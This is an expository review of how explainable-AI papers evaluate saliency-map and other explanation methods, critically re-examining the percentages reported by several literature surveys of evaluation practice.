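# How explainable AI papers evaluate their methods: what the literature surveys have counted

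## Ways to evaluate an explanation, and how a survey counts them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on describing how a machine-learning model works or makes decisions in terms people can understand. The field developed around models, especially deep neural networks, with millions of parameters that people can't read to find out why a particular input led to an output. Some researchers distinguish explainability from interpretability, but most surveys treat them as synonyms, and XAI covers both here.

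Many XAI publications are method papers, which introduce a new technique for producing explanations. Their authors have to show that the explanations are good, but the field has no agreed test for that. Since 2017, several groups have surveyed the literature to count which tests authors use. The published figures for the share of papers that test explanations with people range from under 1% to over 20%. Interpreting these figures requires some knowledge of the tests and of how reviewers calculate the percentages.

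### A heatmap over a chest X-ray

Suppose a classifier trained on labelled chest X-rays gives a new X-ray a high score for "lung lesion", and a radiologist wants to know why. The usual explanation is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which overlays colour on the X-ray, strongest on the regions that supposedly influenced the score most.

There are several ways to make one. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used three. The first, Grad-CAM, draws on the inside of the network. Their convolutional network boils an X-ray down to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and each cell holds 1,024 numbers, one per "channel", where a channel is roughly a visual pattern that the network has learned to detect. Grad-CAM works out how much the lesion score would change if a channel became slightly stronger, averages this over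 the grid, and uses the average as the channel's weight α. The heat in a cell is then

heat(cell) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(cell)),

where Aₖ(cell) is the strength of channel k in that cell. Stretching the grid to the size of the X-ray gives the familiar coloured blobs.

LIME, the second technique, needs no access to the network's internals. It cuts the X-ray into patches, blanks out random selections of them (1,000 altered copies in this case), records the classifier's score each time, and fits a simple linear model in which every patch has a weight. SHAP divides the score among the pixels by comparing the X-ray with a background set of other X-rays. The techniques can give different results for the same classifier, so a heatmap is a hypothesis about the classifier that needs testing. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and for the convolutional network,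 LIME's values correlated only weakly with those of the other two techniques.

### Four tests of the same heatmap

The easiest way to argue for a heatmap method is to show a few heatmaps. A paper might show four X-rays, each with a bright patch over the lesion, and leave readers to conclude that the classifier relied on the right part of the image. A few chosen examples like these are anecdotal evidence, and Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, note that authors may have cherry-picked them. Even if the examples are chosen honestly, readers can't tell by looking whether the classifier or the explanation method is at fault when a heatmap looks wrong. If the bright patch is on the shoulder, the classifier may have relied on the shoulder, or it may have relied on the lesion and the explanation method put the colour in the wrong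 place.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels, based on whether people take part and how close their task is to the real one. Reviewers such as Nauta and colleagues use this classification for tests that go beyond looking at explanations.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formula to compute a proxy metric for the quality of an explanation. *RISE* (Petsiuk et al., 2018) defined one such metric for heatmaps, called deletion. It deletes the pixels of the X-ray from the hottest down and runs the classifier again after each step. The score is the area under the curve of the probability of "lesion" against the share of pixels deleted. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.1 once the hottest 5% of pixels are gone, the area is small, and the heatmap seems to have marked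 what the classifier depended on. If the probability stays near 0.9 until half the X-ray is blank, the hottest pixels were not the ones the classifier depended on. A companion metric, insertion, adds pixels from the hottest down and gives a higher score when the probability rises quickly.

Deletion has a known flaw. The removed region has to be filled with something, and a lung X-ray with a black square in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the predicted probability may fall simply because the image is unnatural. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites earlier work in which filling with a fixed value confounded the results, and newer procedures that try to keep the altered image realistic. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, compares how deletion, insertion and two related metrics rank heatmap methods.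 The rankings often disagree, so an author's choice of metric can affect which method comes first. The review attributes the disagreement partly to these unnatural images.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxy metrics are most appropriate when experiments with people have validated that kind of model or explanation. They also accept these metrics when a method is too immature to test with people, or when such a test would be unethical.

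Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task. Lay participants might look at X-rays with heatmaps and predict the classifier's answer, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. A correct prediction counts even when the classifier is wrong about the patient, because it shows that the participant has understood something about the classifier. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) asked 64 participants to predict whether a classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new everyday photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs with the classifier's results, and half the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12. The heatmap group predicted correctly 60.7% of the time and the other group 55.1%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.045),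 though random guessing would have given about 50%. Uninformative explanations may even make people worse at predicting the classifier, as happened to participants who trained with them in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021).

This level suits general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can grasp under severe time pressure. It also suits studies whose intended users are hard to recruit, since lay people cost less and are more numerous. The simplified task must still keep the essential features of the real one, and identifying a cat in a photograph is quite different from identifying a lesion in a lung.

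At the third level, application-grounded evaluation, the intended users or other domain experts do their real task. For the X-ray heatmap, this means radiologists looking for lesions. It tests how the heatmap affects their decisions, which a deletion score does not measure. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 113 radiologists each read 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lesion. All the radiologists saw a classifier's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of a radiologist's accuracy on X-rays with lesions and accuracy on those without, was 83.8% with the heatmap and 79.1% without it. Both groups caught 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. When the classifier was wrong, radiologists with the heatmap overruled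 it 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for those without it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level whenever the researcher has a concrete application in mind, because it directly tests the system on its intended task. They accept a shortened or partial version of the task as long as domain experts do it. This allowance is relevant to experiments like this one, which the radiologists completed through an online form.

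Their rule for choosing a level is that the claim should match the evaluation. Researchers who claim that their heatmaps help radiologists should report an experiment with radiologists, or at least one on a closely related task, while those who claim only to have optimised a formal criterion can report the criterion. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, order the levels from tests that take little effort but give little information to demanding tests of a specific use. They add a level that replaces the user with a second machine-learning model, trained on the information a user would see. They propose using it to screen candidates before a user study, not to replace the study.

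### Why a plausible heatmap need not be faithful

A good result on one of these tests does not guarantee a good result on another, mainly because an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model does) is different from its plausibility (how reasonable it looks to a person). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out this distinction for language models.

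Classifiers of X-rays sometimes learn shortcuts, features of a hospital or its equipment that happen to go with disease. Suppose the lesion classifier relies on a letter that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful heatmap would highlight that corner. This would look absurd to a radiologist, but the radiologist needs to know that the classifier relies on the letter. Now suppose an explanation method shades any round spot in the lungs, regardless of what the classifier did. Its heatmaps would look excellent but be false. This second case is plausible, because Adebayo and colleagues, whose work Nauta and colleagues discuss, showed that heatmaps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines and has no connection with the classifier. They proposed replacing the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers and checking whether the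 heatmap changes. If it hardly does, it cannot be showing what the classifier learned.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people, including experts, cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Their objection also applies to automatic comparisons with a human answer. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations, scores plausibility by dividing the area that a heatmap shares with an expert's outline by the total area the two cover. This is a proxy metric because the scoring involves no participants, but it measures agreement with the expert, so a "functionally grounded" evaluation does not necessarily test faithfulness. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested chest X-ray heatmaps by measuring their overlap with regions marked by radiologists and by covering patches of the X-ray to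 see whether the output changed. Every vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) failed at least one check, while the classifiers trained on X-rays passed them all.

Success with real users does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. An X-ray version would shade a random bit of lung when the classifier is right and empty background when it is wrong. Radiologists would quickly learn to ignore the classifier whenever the background was shaded, and their diagnoses would improve, even though no heatmap had shown them anything the classifier used. The case is fictional, but any correlation between good-looking explanations and correct outputs, even a weaker one, will help users.

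In practice, even that correlation may be missing. Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 decisions by each of two classifiers, on X-rays from the training hospital and two external sites. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the classifiers flagged were wrong, and the heatmaps for wrong flags usually looked as anatomically reasonable as those for correct ones. This doesn't prove that the maps were unfaithful, since the Grad-CAM maps had passed the random-parameter check and a classifier can rely on the right part of the chest and still get the answer wrong.

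### From a pile of papers to a percentage

A survey of evaluation practice sorts papers by which of these tests their authors ran. Reviewers who do this systematically set their procedure in advance, and each step affects the final numbers.

Surveys begin with a search string, the combination of words that a paper must contain to enter the pool. Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve computer-science conferences for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and got 606 papers. A title search like this misses heatmap papers whose titles mention only saliency maps, such as the one by Chapagai and colleagues. Where a survey searches also matters. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies on heatmaps, adapted its string to each database and retrieved 3,720 publications from Google Scholar but 32 from the ACM Digital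 Library, where it searched abstracts. Its Google Scholar string also required a phrase such as "user study" or "participants", which is sensible for finding user studies but means the pool can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Surveyors then apply an inclusion rule to the papers they retrieved. Nauta and colleagues first dropped companion papers such as workshop papers and tutorials, which left 494. They then kept only original work that introduces, applies or evaluates a method for explaining a machine-learning model, which left 361.

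Next the reviewers assign each paper to an evaluation type using a coding scheme, a set of categories with rules for deciding between them. Some papers are hard to classify. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays, first without and then with a heatmap, and also rated each heatmap's usefulness from 1 to 5. The reviewers have to decide whether a sample of three is enough to count, and whether the ratings would have counted without the diagnoses. They also need rules for papers that use several tests and for which parts of a paper to read. Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, so their count would leave out a user study that appears only in an appendix.

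Because such decisions involve judgement, careful reviewers have two or more people code the same papers independently and report coder agreement, how often they chose the same code. The raw percentage can overstate agreement when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 papers as containing a user study, and they agree on 5 of these. They also agree on 85 papers without one, so their raw agreement is 90%. Coders who each said "yes" at random a tenth of the time would be expected to agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of papers. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is mediocre.

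The last choice is the denominator, the set of papers over which the reviewers compute the share. Nauta and colleagues collected evaluation techniques from all 361 papers, but to measure how new methods are evaluated they used only the 312 papers that introduce one, because the other 49 would have skewed the result. Other denominators can change a figure much more. Suppose a search retrieves 2,000 papers, of which 100 introduce an explanation method, and 20 of those 100 report a user study. If no other retrieved paper reports one, user studies appear in 20% of the method papers and 1% of the papers retrieved. If 4 of the 20 had domain experts doing their real task, application-grounded evaluation appears in 4% of the method papers and 0.2% of the papers retrieved.

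## The first counts, 2017 to 2019

Four publications from 2017 to 2019 include counts of how papers evaluate explanations. Their samples end by 2018, so the counts reveal little about current practice. One publication made a quick check to support an argument, and the other three were broad reviews that covered evaluation among many other topics. Later papers have misreported some of the results.

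### How many papers tested with people

The smallest count comes from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), who argue in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* that AI researchers mostly build explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. They suspected that the field ignored psychology and rarely ran experiments with people. To check, they took the 23 articles listed under "Related Work" on the website of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had invited people to send in relevant papers, and the list ranged from a 1991 article on expert systems to Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper on levels of evaluation. Miller and colleagues dropped one article, a survey of psychological research on explanation, and judged 5 of the other 22 off topic.

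Each of the 22 papers could receive two scores. The "data driven" score was 0 if the paper cited no behavioural research on how people explain things, 1 if it cited such research, and 2 if it also derived an explanation algorithm from it. The "validation" score was 1 if the paper's own evaluation used data from human behavioural studies and 0 otherwise. Reviews and position papers got no validation score, since they had no algorithm or model to evaluate.

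The 23 papers came from a reading list, and Miller and colleagues score them one by one in their appendix. They give a 1 for validation to 4 of the 14 on-topic papers that could be scored, or 29%, including the paper that introduced LIME, the patch-blanking technique. With the off-topic papers included, the count is 5 of 19, or 26%. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the validation criterion, incorrectly reports that the workshop had published the 23 papers and that none of them included any empirical testing. The misreading is understandable, because Miller and colleagues themselves conclude that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken", a much stronger claim than their own table supports.

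The social science scores also contain minor errors. The text reports four on-topic papers that cited relevant social science, including one that built a model on it, but the table gives four papers a score of 1 and a fifth a score of 2. That fifth paper is a review, although a score of 2 required an algorithm. These errors don't affect the validation scores, but a second coder would probably have caught them, and Miller and colleagues don't report any measure of agreement between coders.

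The validation criterion is also coarse. It doesn't record who the participants were, how many took part or what they did, so a study with a few students and a study with many doctors would both score 1. It also doesn't distinguish between what Doshi-Velez and Kim call human-grounded and application-grounded evaluation.

The sample was also small. If the 14 papers were a random draw from the field, a 95% confidence interval around 29% would run from about 12% to 55%. But people had submitted whatever they thought relevant, so even that range understates the uncertainty. The scan shows that some papers tested with people, but not how many in the field did. Miller and colleagues called it illustrative and nowhere near comprehensive. They also didn't call for an experiment in every paper, and accepted proxy studies as valid, especially for methods in early development.

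*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed a neighbouring literature and had very different results. Of its 62 papers, 59% (roughly 37) had a user study, 32% (about 20) had no evaluation, and the remaining 9% (5 or 6) had an algorithmic evaluation, using measures that the researchers had devised for their own explanation problem.

These papers concern robots and software agents that explain their own actions, such as a factory robot working alongside people, a virtual firefighter for training crisis managers, and a health assistant for children with diabetes. Anjomshoae and colleagues collected 303 papers and kept those from 2008 or later in which the agent communicates an explicit explanation, whether by text, images or coloured lights. They left out research on interpreting machine-learning models, such as papers on X-ray heatmaps. All the papers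 they kept come from research on how people interact or collaborate with agents and robots, where experiments with participants are probably more routine than in machine learning, so the 59% can't be generalised to XAI as a whole.

Second-hand accounts of these figures can be much gloomier. According to *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), the 59% conducted "only an informal user study" and the 9% conducted "thorough evaluations with well-defined metrics". Neither "informal" nor "thorough" is a category in the original, so there is no definition to check. The closest passage says that most of the papers either lacked an evaluation or ran a user study in a relatively simple scenario. But a study with a simple scenario isn't necessarily informal. Alqaraawi and colleagues' heatmap experiment with cats and horses had a simple scenario and was a controlled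 comparison of two groups.

The 2024 version also reverses the original ranking by presenting algorithmic measures as the rigorous option. Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest that some authors chose those measures because they lacked the time or the participants for a user study.

Anjomshoae and colleagues assessed quality separately. At least two reviewers graded each paper on, among other things, how well it stated and analysed its results: 12 papers were graded good, 23 arguable and 27 poor. Anjomshoae and colleagues attributed the low grades to the many papers that reported no evaluation results, but only about 20 papers had no evaluation, so at least a few of the poor grades went to papers that had one. They don't say whether those evaluations were user studies.

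The review also doesn't list which papers fell into which evaluation group. Evaluation was the eighth of nine research questions, and the answer takes up a paragraph and a pie chart. Reviews in which evaluation is one code among many usually have this weakness. The coders record that a user study exists and move on, and readers can't check the coding or learn much about the studies. Miller and colleagues' scan was far smaller, but their appendix lets anyone correct the "none".

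### How many papers had any evaluation at all

Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, which first appeared in 2017, used a looser standard. They counted any evaluation of the explanations, with or without people, that went beyond a toy example. Of the 190 studies they reviewed, 21% met this standard. The sample goes back to the 1980s and they ran their search in August 2016, although the studies are usually described as dating from 1990 to 2017.

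Nunes and Jannach studied "advice-giving systems", a label that covers expert systems, knowledge-based systems, decision support systems and recommender systems. A medical expert system might list the rules that led it to a diagnosis, and a film recommender might point out that similar users liked the film. They found 1,209 papers in four databases and kept 217. Of these, 101 propose a new explanation technique and 89 describe a tool with an explanation facility, which together make up the 190. The other 27 are 22 evaluations of forms of explanation and 5 discussions of foundations.

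This literature only partly overlaps with what people now call XAI. The survey included only explanations that addressed an end user and concerned a specific decision, which excluded visualisations that help data scientists understand a model. Knowledge-based methods, more than half of them rule-based, outnumbered machine learning methods by 142 to 51.

Nunes and Jannach disqualified worked examples even when the authors had called them case studies. That left 40 papers with an evaluation, or 21.1% (their text also gives 21.5%, apparently a slip). The average hides large differences by period and type of paper:

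| Papers with an evaluation | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010 to August 2016 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New techniques | 0 of 15 | 5 of 23 | 11 of 22 | 19 of 41 | 35 of 101 |
| Tools | 0 of 17 | 3 of 39 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 15 | 5 of 89 |
| Both | 0 of 32 | 8 of 62 | 12 of 40 | 20 of 56 | 40 of 190 |

Among papers since 2010 that introduced new techniques, 46% had an evaluation, and this is the relevant figure for comparison with later surveys of method papers. The commonly quoted figure of 21% is so low mainly because the sample includes decades of tool papers, hardly any of which evaluated their explanations.

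The table also shows the share of papers with an evaluation rising from 13% in the 1990s to 36% after 2010. Well over half of this rise comes from the decline of tool papers, which made up 63% of the papers in the 1990s and only 27% after 2010. If the proportion of tools had stayed at its 1990s level and each type of paper had kept its post-2010 evaluation rate, the share after 2010 would have been about 21%. Among new techniques, the share climbed steeply between the 1990s and the 2000s, then levelled off.

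Nunes and Jannach offer two reasons for the missing evaluations. Standards for expert systems papers were probably lower in the 1980s and 1990s, and explanation was a secondary topic in some papers. For example, a paper might present a recommendation algorithm with tests of its recommendations but not of the explanations that came with them. A paper counted as having no evaluation can therefore still contain experiments.

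User studies made up only 52% of the evaluations behind the 21% figure, so roughly one in nine of the 190 papers had one. Most of the other evaluations used an automatic measure, such as the fraction of a user's preferred features that the explanation mentions, and three looked only at computing speed. Nunes and Jannach did not count 22 evaluation papers among the 190, all of which reported user studies. Including them would raise the share of papers with user studies to about a fifth.

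Across the review's 45 user studies with a known number of participants, including those in the evaluation papers, the median was 54 people and the range 7 to 556. Questionnaires about participants' opinions were the most common measure. Only ten studies made a simple comparison between having an explanation and having none, and four made no comparison at all. One researcher coded each paper and consulted a second only in borderline cases, so the review has no measure of agreement between coders. The count was 40 papers out of 190, so changing a few doubtful decisions about what counts as a toy example would shift the result by a percentage point or two, which is small compared with the gap between techniques and tools.

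### The disputed 5%

The lowest early figure, 5%, comes from Adadi and Berrada (2018), *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, a general survey of XAI. Later papers agree on the number but differ on what it measures. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that only 5% of studies conducted an empirical evaluation, meaning a study with people. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports, without naming the survey, that only 5% of 381 XAI papers explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation of XAI methods.

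The two versions have very different meanings. Five per cent of 381 is about 19 papers. On the first reading, these are the papers that included an evaluation with people, and the other 362 did not. On the second, they are the papers that focused on evaluation, and the 362 may include any number of method papers that also included a user study. The LIME paper mainly introduced a technique but also reported tests of it with people, so it would be among the 19 on the first reading and among the 362 on the second. A paper like Alqaraawi and colleagues', whose main purpose is to evaluate heatmaps, would be among the 19 on both.

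Stefanowski's version is more likely. A survey that maps a field's approaches and trends would naturally sort papers by topic, and "focused on evaluation" is a topic. Checking whether each of 381 papers contained a user study would have been a different and much more laborious task. The other version also appears right before a sentence that misdescribes Anjomshoae and colleagues' user studies as "informal", so its paraphrasing may be unreliable.

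This argument rests on plausibility, and neither paraphrase includes the coding rule that would settle the matter. The other early counts don't settle it either. About 11% of Nunes and Jannach's technique and tool papers had user studies, so a true rate of 5% in some other sample would be low but not implausible. The two quantities do differ in their full sample, where 22 of the 217 papers (10%) were primarily evaluations and about a fifth reported a user study of some kind.

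If the 5% describes a topic, it measures how few researchers had made evaluation their main subject by 2018. It would then be wrong to cite it as a testing rate, because it doesn't estimate how many method papers included a test.

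## Conference papers coded by hand: Nauta and colleagues

Nauta and colleagues focused their 2023 review in *ACM Computing Surveys* on evaluation and published the rules they used to code each paper. Readers can therefore work out what most of their percentages mean, which they can't do for Adadi and Berrada's 5%. Of the papers that introduced an explanation method, a third relied on anecdotal evidence alone and about a fifth reported a user study. Only about 5% tested with domain experts, a figure readers have to calculate by multiplying two percentages in the review.

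### Which papers they read

All twelve conferences have the highest grade, A*, in CORE, a ranking of computer-science conferences. They include general AI and machine-learning conferences such as AAAI, NeurIPS and ICML, and specialist ones for computer vision (CVPR and ICCV), language processing (ACL) and information retrieval (SIGIR). Nauta and colleagues took papers from 2014 to 2020, partly because annual conference series devoted to explainability began in 2014. They searched the titles in May 2021 and then narrowed the results:

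| Step | Papers left | What the reviewers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Title search | 606 | |
| Full papers only | 494 | Workshop papers, tutorials, demonstrations, extended abstracts and the like |
| On topic | 361 | Papers that use "explain" or "interpret" in another sense, or that explain data and not a model |
| Method papers | 312 | Papers that only apply or evaluate existing methods |

More than a quarter of the 494 full papers were off topic, even though they had "explain" or "interpret" in the title. The reviewers searched only titles because they found that searching abstracts or full texts for such common words brought in far more irrelevant papers. They knew they would miss some relevant work, but accepted this to keep the reading manageable.

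The sample is very different from Nunes and Jannach's, which consisted mostly of knowledge-based methods. Three quarters of the 312 method papers explain neural networks. Most of them (64%) explain single predictions, as a heatmap does for one X-ray.

### How they coded an evaluation

The reviewers first asked whether a paper supported its explanations with anecdotal evidence alone. If the paper offered more evidence, they wrote a short description of each evaluation, noted whether it was quantitative or qualitative, and recorded which aspect of the explanation it tested. They also noted whether each evaluation involved users and, if it did, labelled it as application-grounded or human-grounded. A paper with several evaluations could receive several of these codes.

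Nauta and colleagues didn't count some results as evaluations. In a hypothetical paper on a new heatmap method for chest X-rays, the authors might report that the classifier is 94% accurate, that each heatmap takes a fifth of a second to compute, and that the heatmaps revealed the classifier's reliance on a letter printed in the corner. The accuracy describes the classifier, and the computing time has no direct bearing on the quality of the explanation. To discover the reliance on the letter, the authors assumed the heatmaps were good and used them to study the classifier. If they added only a few sample heatmaps, the paper would have only anecdotal evidence under the protocol.

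The rule about discoveries is the most debatable of these. Developers who find a fault through an explanation and then confirm it by other means have shown that the method can be useful. An unconfirmed discovery, though, is one more hand-picked example, and a count that included it would also have to include most anecdotal evidence.

To record what each evaluation tested, Nauta and colleagues drew from the conceptual literature twelve desirable properties, which they call the Co-12 because every name begins with "co". Six concern the content of an explanation, three its presentation and three its relation to the user. They call faithfulness "correctness", for example, and plausibility "coherence". Compactness is the size of an explanation, on the assumption that people can take in five features more easily than fifty.

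Coding with the Co-12 separates tests that otherwise look alike. Nauta and colleagues use the well-known example of a bad classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that marks the snow is correct, because the classifier used it. But the same heatmap would score low on coherence if researchers measured its overlap with an outline of the animal. Both tests produce a number without participants, so a coder with only one category for "quantitative" would treat them as equivalent.

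The coders also classified each test by what it measures, even when the paper's authors had described it differently. In a common test, fidelity, researchers might train a small decision tree to imitate a neural network and report that the two give the same answer for 95% of inputs. Some authors present this as evidence of correctness, but Nauta and colleagues code it as completeness, because the tree may reach the same answers by a different route. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that for any classifier one can construct another with identical outputs and arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps. Coding a test this way requires understanding it, so reading by hand has a clear advantage over searching for words such as "faithful".

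### How many papers tested with people, and with experts

The review gives its results as percentages. The numbers of papers below follow from them and are approximate:

| Evaluation | Share as reported | Papers | Share of the 312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotal evidence only | 33% of method papers | 103 | 33% |
| Quantitative evaluation | 58% of method papers | 181 | 58% |
| User study | 22% of method papers | 69 | 22% |
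| User study with domain experts | 23% of user studies | 16 | 5% |

The categories overlap. Papers with only anecdotal evidence can't have a quantitative evaluation or a user study, which leaves 67% of the papers for those two groups. Since 58% and 22% add up to 80%, at least 13% of the papers must have both. The protocol also labels user studies as quantitative or qualitative, so the 58% probably includes some papers whose only numbers came from participants, and it can't be read as the share that used automatic metrics. Between 36% and 45% of the papers must have quantitative results but no user study.

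About 9% of the papers had no quantitative evaluation but did not rely on anecdotal evidence alone. The review gives no separate figure for this group, which may include papers with qualitative user studies. It reports that some authors skipped quantitative tests because they supported their claims with mathematical theory, while others argued that their model was interpretable by design and so left nothing to test. Nauta and colleagues cite two objections to the second argument. Lipton points out that even a transparent model can be too large for a person to follow, such as a decision tree with thousands of branches. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest holding models presented as interpretable to the same standard as any other explanation.

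The 5% is the figure closest to real-task evaluation, but it's rough. The review equates testing with domain experts and application-grounded evaluation, though a study can be one without the other. Radiologists who rate heatmaps from 1 to 5 are domain experts, but they aren't diagnosing patients. The intended users of a film recommender are lay people, so a study in which they use it to choose films could be a real-task evaluation without any experts. The 5% also represents only about 16 papers, so recoding three of them would change the share by a percentage point.

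### How later papers cite the figures

Nauta and colleagues report the last two results in one line: 22% evaluated with human subjects, "of which 23%" did so with domain experts. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* drops "of which" and reports that "23% of the research was evaluated using domain experts". This can't be right, because 23% of the 312 papers is about 72, and only about 69 had a user study of any kind, including those with experts. The error makes testing with experts look more than four times as common as it was.

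Other citations give the right number but apply it too broadly. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the EU's data protection law, reports that only 20% of methods "for the whole field of XAI" have user studies. Nauta and colleagues partly invite this reading, since they consider their venues representative enough to extrapolate to the whole XAI literature. But the figure describes method papers at twelve conferences, and they didn't test the extrapolation against papers from other venues. Suh and colleagues more carefully specify top AI and machine-learning conferences. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) gives the number of papers, the period and the 22% correctly but doesn't mention the venues.

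### What the quantitative evaluations measured

A paper counted toward the 58% even if it reported only one number. Of the papers with a quantitative evaluation, most tested one or two of the twelve properties, and 73 (about 40%) tested exactly one, which was often coherence. Overall, papers most often tested coherence and completeness, followed by correctness, compactness and covariate complexity (whether people can understand the features in an explanation).

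The 58% should therefore not be read as the share of papers that tested faithfulness. The review's catalogue of automatic methods, which draws on all 361 papers, lists 62 that compared explanations with an expected answer, such as a human-drawn outline or a reference text, and 31 that deleted or added features step by step, as the deletion and insertion metrics do. Only five used Adebayo and colleagues' random-parameter check.

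The share of method papers with only anecdotal evidence also varied by conference. It was roughly half at the more application-oriented conferences and 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones. The overall 33% therefore depends partly on the mix of conferences. NeurIPS contributed the most papers, and a sample with more applied conferences would probably have had a higher share. Conferences also differed widely in how often authors ran user studies, but Nauta and colleagues saw no similar divide between applied and theoretical ones.

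### The change from year to year

Nauta and colleagues plotted the shares by year from 2016, since their sample included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015. Among papers introducing new methods, the share with only anecdotal evidence fell between 2016 and 2020, the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly, and the share with a user study stayed at around 20%. The number of user studies still rose every year because the field was growing quickly.

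The reviewers conclude that evaluation practice is maturing. Their strongest evidence is the decline in purely anecdotal papers, but it covers only five years and they report no statistical test. They also found that papers that only apply or evaluate existing methods became much more common in 2019 and 2020. These papers are not among the 312, so the yearly shares don't reflect some of the growth in evaluation research.

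Nauta and colleagues also compare their 58% with older counts, but this comparison is weaker. They take the difference from Nunes and Jannach's 21% as a sign that evaluation has become more extensive, though they acknowledge that their choice of venues may have had an influence. The fairer comparison is with Nunes and Jannach's 46% for new techniques since 2010. Even that gap is hard to interpret, because only the 46% includes evaluations without numbers.

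The other older figure in the comparison is Adadi and Berrada's 5%, which Nauta and colleagues describe as the share of papers that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. This is the third competing interpretation of that figure, and until someone establishes which is correct, the 5% can't be used as the starting point of a trend.

### Limits of the sample and the coding

The title search missed papers whose titles name only a technique. It also missed papers that call their subject "transparency" or "intelligibility", and it isn't obvious whether their authors test with people more or less often than authors in the sample.

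None of the review's twelve conferences is devoted to human-computer interaction, where experiments with participants are routine, and the sample has no medical journals, whose authors have easier access to doctors. Both omissions probably make the share of user studies lower than in XAI research in general. But the sample also leaves out less selective conferences and journals, where authors may face less pressure to evaluate their methods at all, and this could make the share higher. The review offers no data for comparing the size of these effects.

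Skipping appendices has a more predictable effect, because it can only lower the coded share of papers with user studies. Conference papers have page limits, and when authors who run out of space move a small user study to the supplement, the coder misses it and may even record the paper as having only anecdotal evidence. Measuring the undercount would require reading the appendices.

Coder agreement is the weakest part of the documentation. The nine authors divided the papers among themselves, and a second reviewer checked the inclusion decision for only 81 of them. The two reviewers agreed on 68 of these, or 84%. Cohen's kappa was 0.625, which implies that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. These figures probably understate how well the reviewers agreed in general, because the original reviewer had been unsure about most of the 81 papers.

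The 81 double checks concerned only whether a paper belonged in the review. The supplement has no agreement figure for the evaluation codes, on which the 33%, 58%, 22% and 23% are based. The reviewers discussed doubtful cases, and the first author went over the evaluation categories for every included paper. That should have evened out differences among nine people, but it doesn't show how often an independent coder would have made the same decisions. The 33% probably depends more on the coder than the 22% does, because a user study is fairly easy to recognise, while a qualitative evaluation is harder to tell apart from a set of well-chosen examples.

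### Whether user studies reward plausible explanations

Nauta and colleagues are mainly interested in automatic metrics and leave user studies to the supplement. They don't treat the low share of user studies as a problem in itself, and they collect several practical arguments for testing without people. User studies take time and money, and small changes to the settings of an explanation method can produce thousands of different explanations, more than any group of participants could assess. Machine-learning researchers often recruit participants through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which critics say are largely unregulated and pay poorly. User studies are also rarely comparable with one another, and few researchers can replicate them. Greenberg and Buxton, who study human-computer interaction, add that testing a design with users too early can lead designers to drop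 a creative idea or pursue a poor one.

Ancona and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect, at the expense of methods that may reflect the network more closely. For example, if radiologists compared two heatmaps for the classifier that relies on a letter in the corner of the X-ray, they would probably prefer an unfaithful one that marks the lung to one that marks the letter. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced the deletion metric, made a similar case for keeping people out of the evaluation.

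Experts face this difficulty too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that a model may use statistical patterns that people don't yet know about, so an expert could reject a correct explanation. The paper argues that faithfulness metrics can also mislead researchers, who usually have no correct explanation to compare against when they work with real data.

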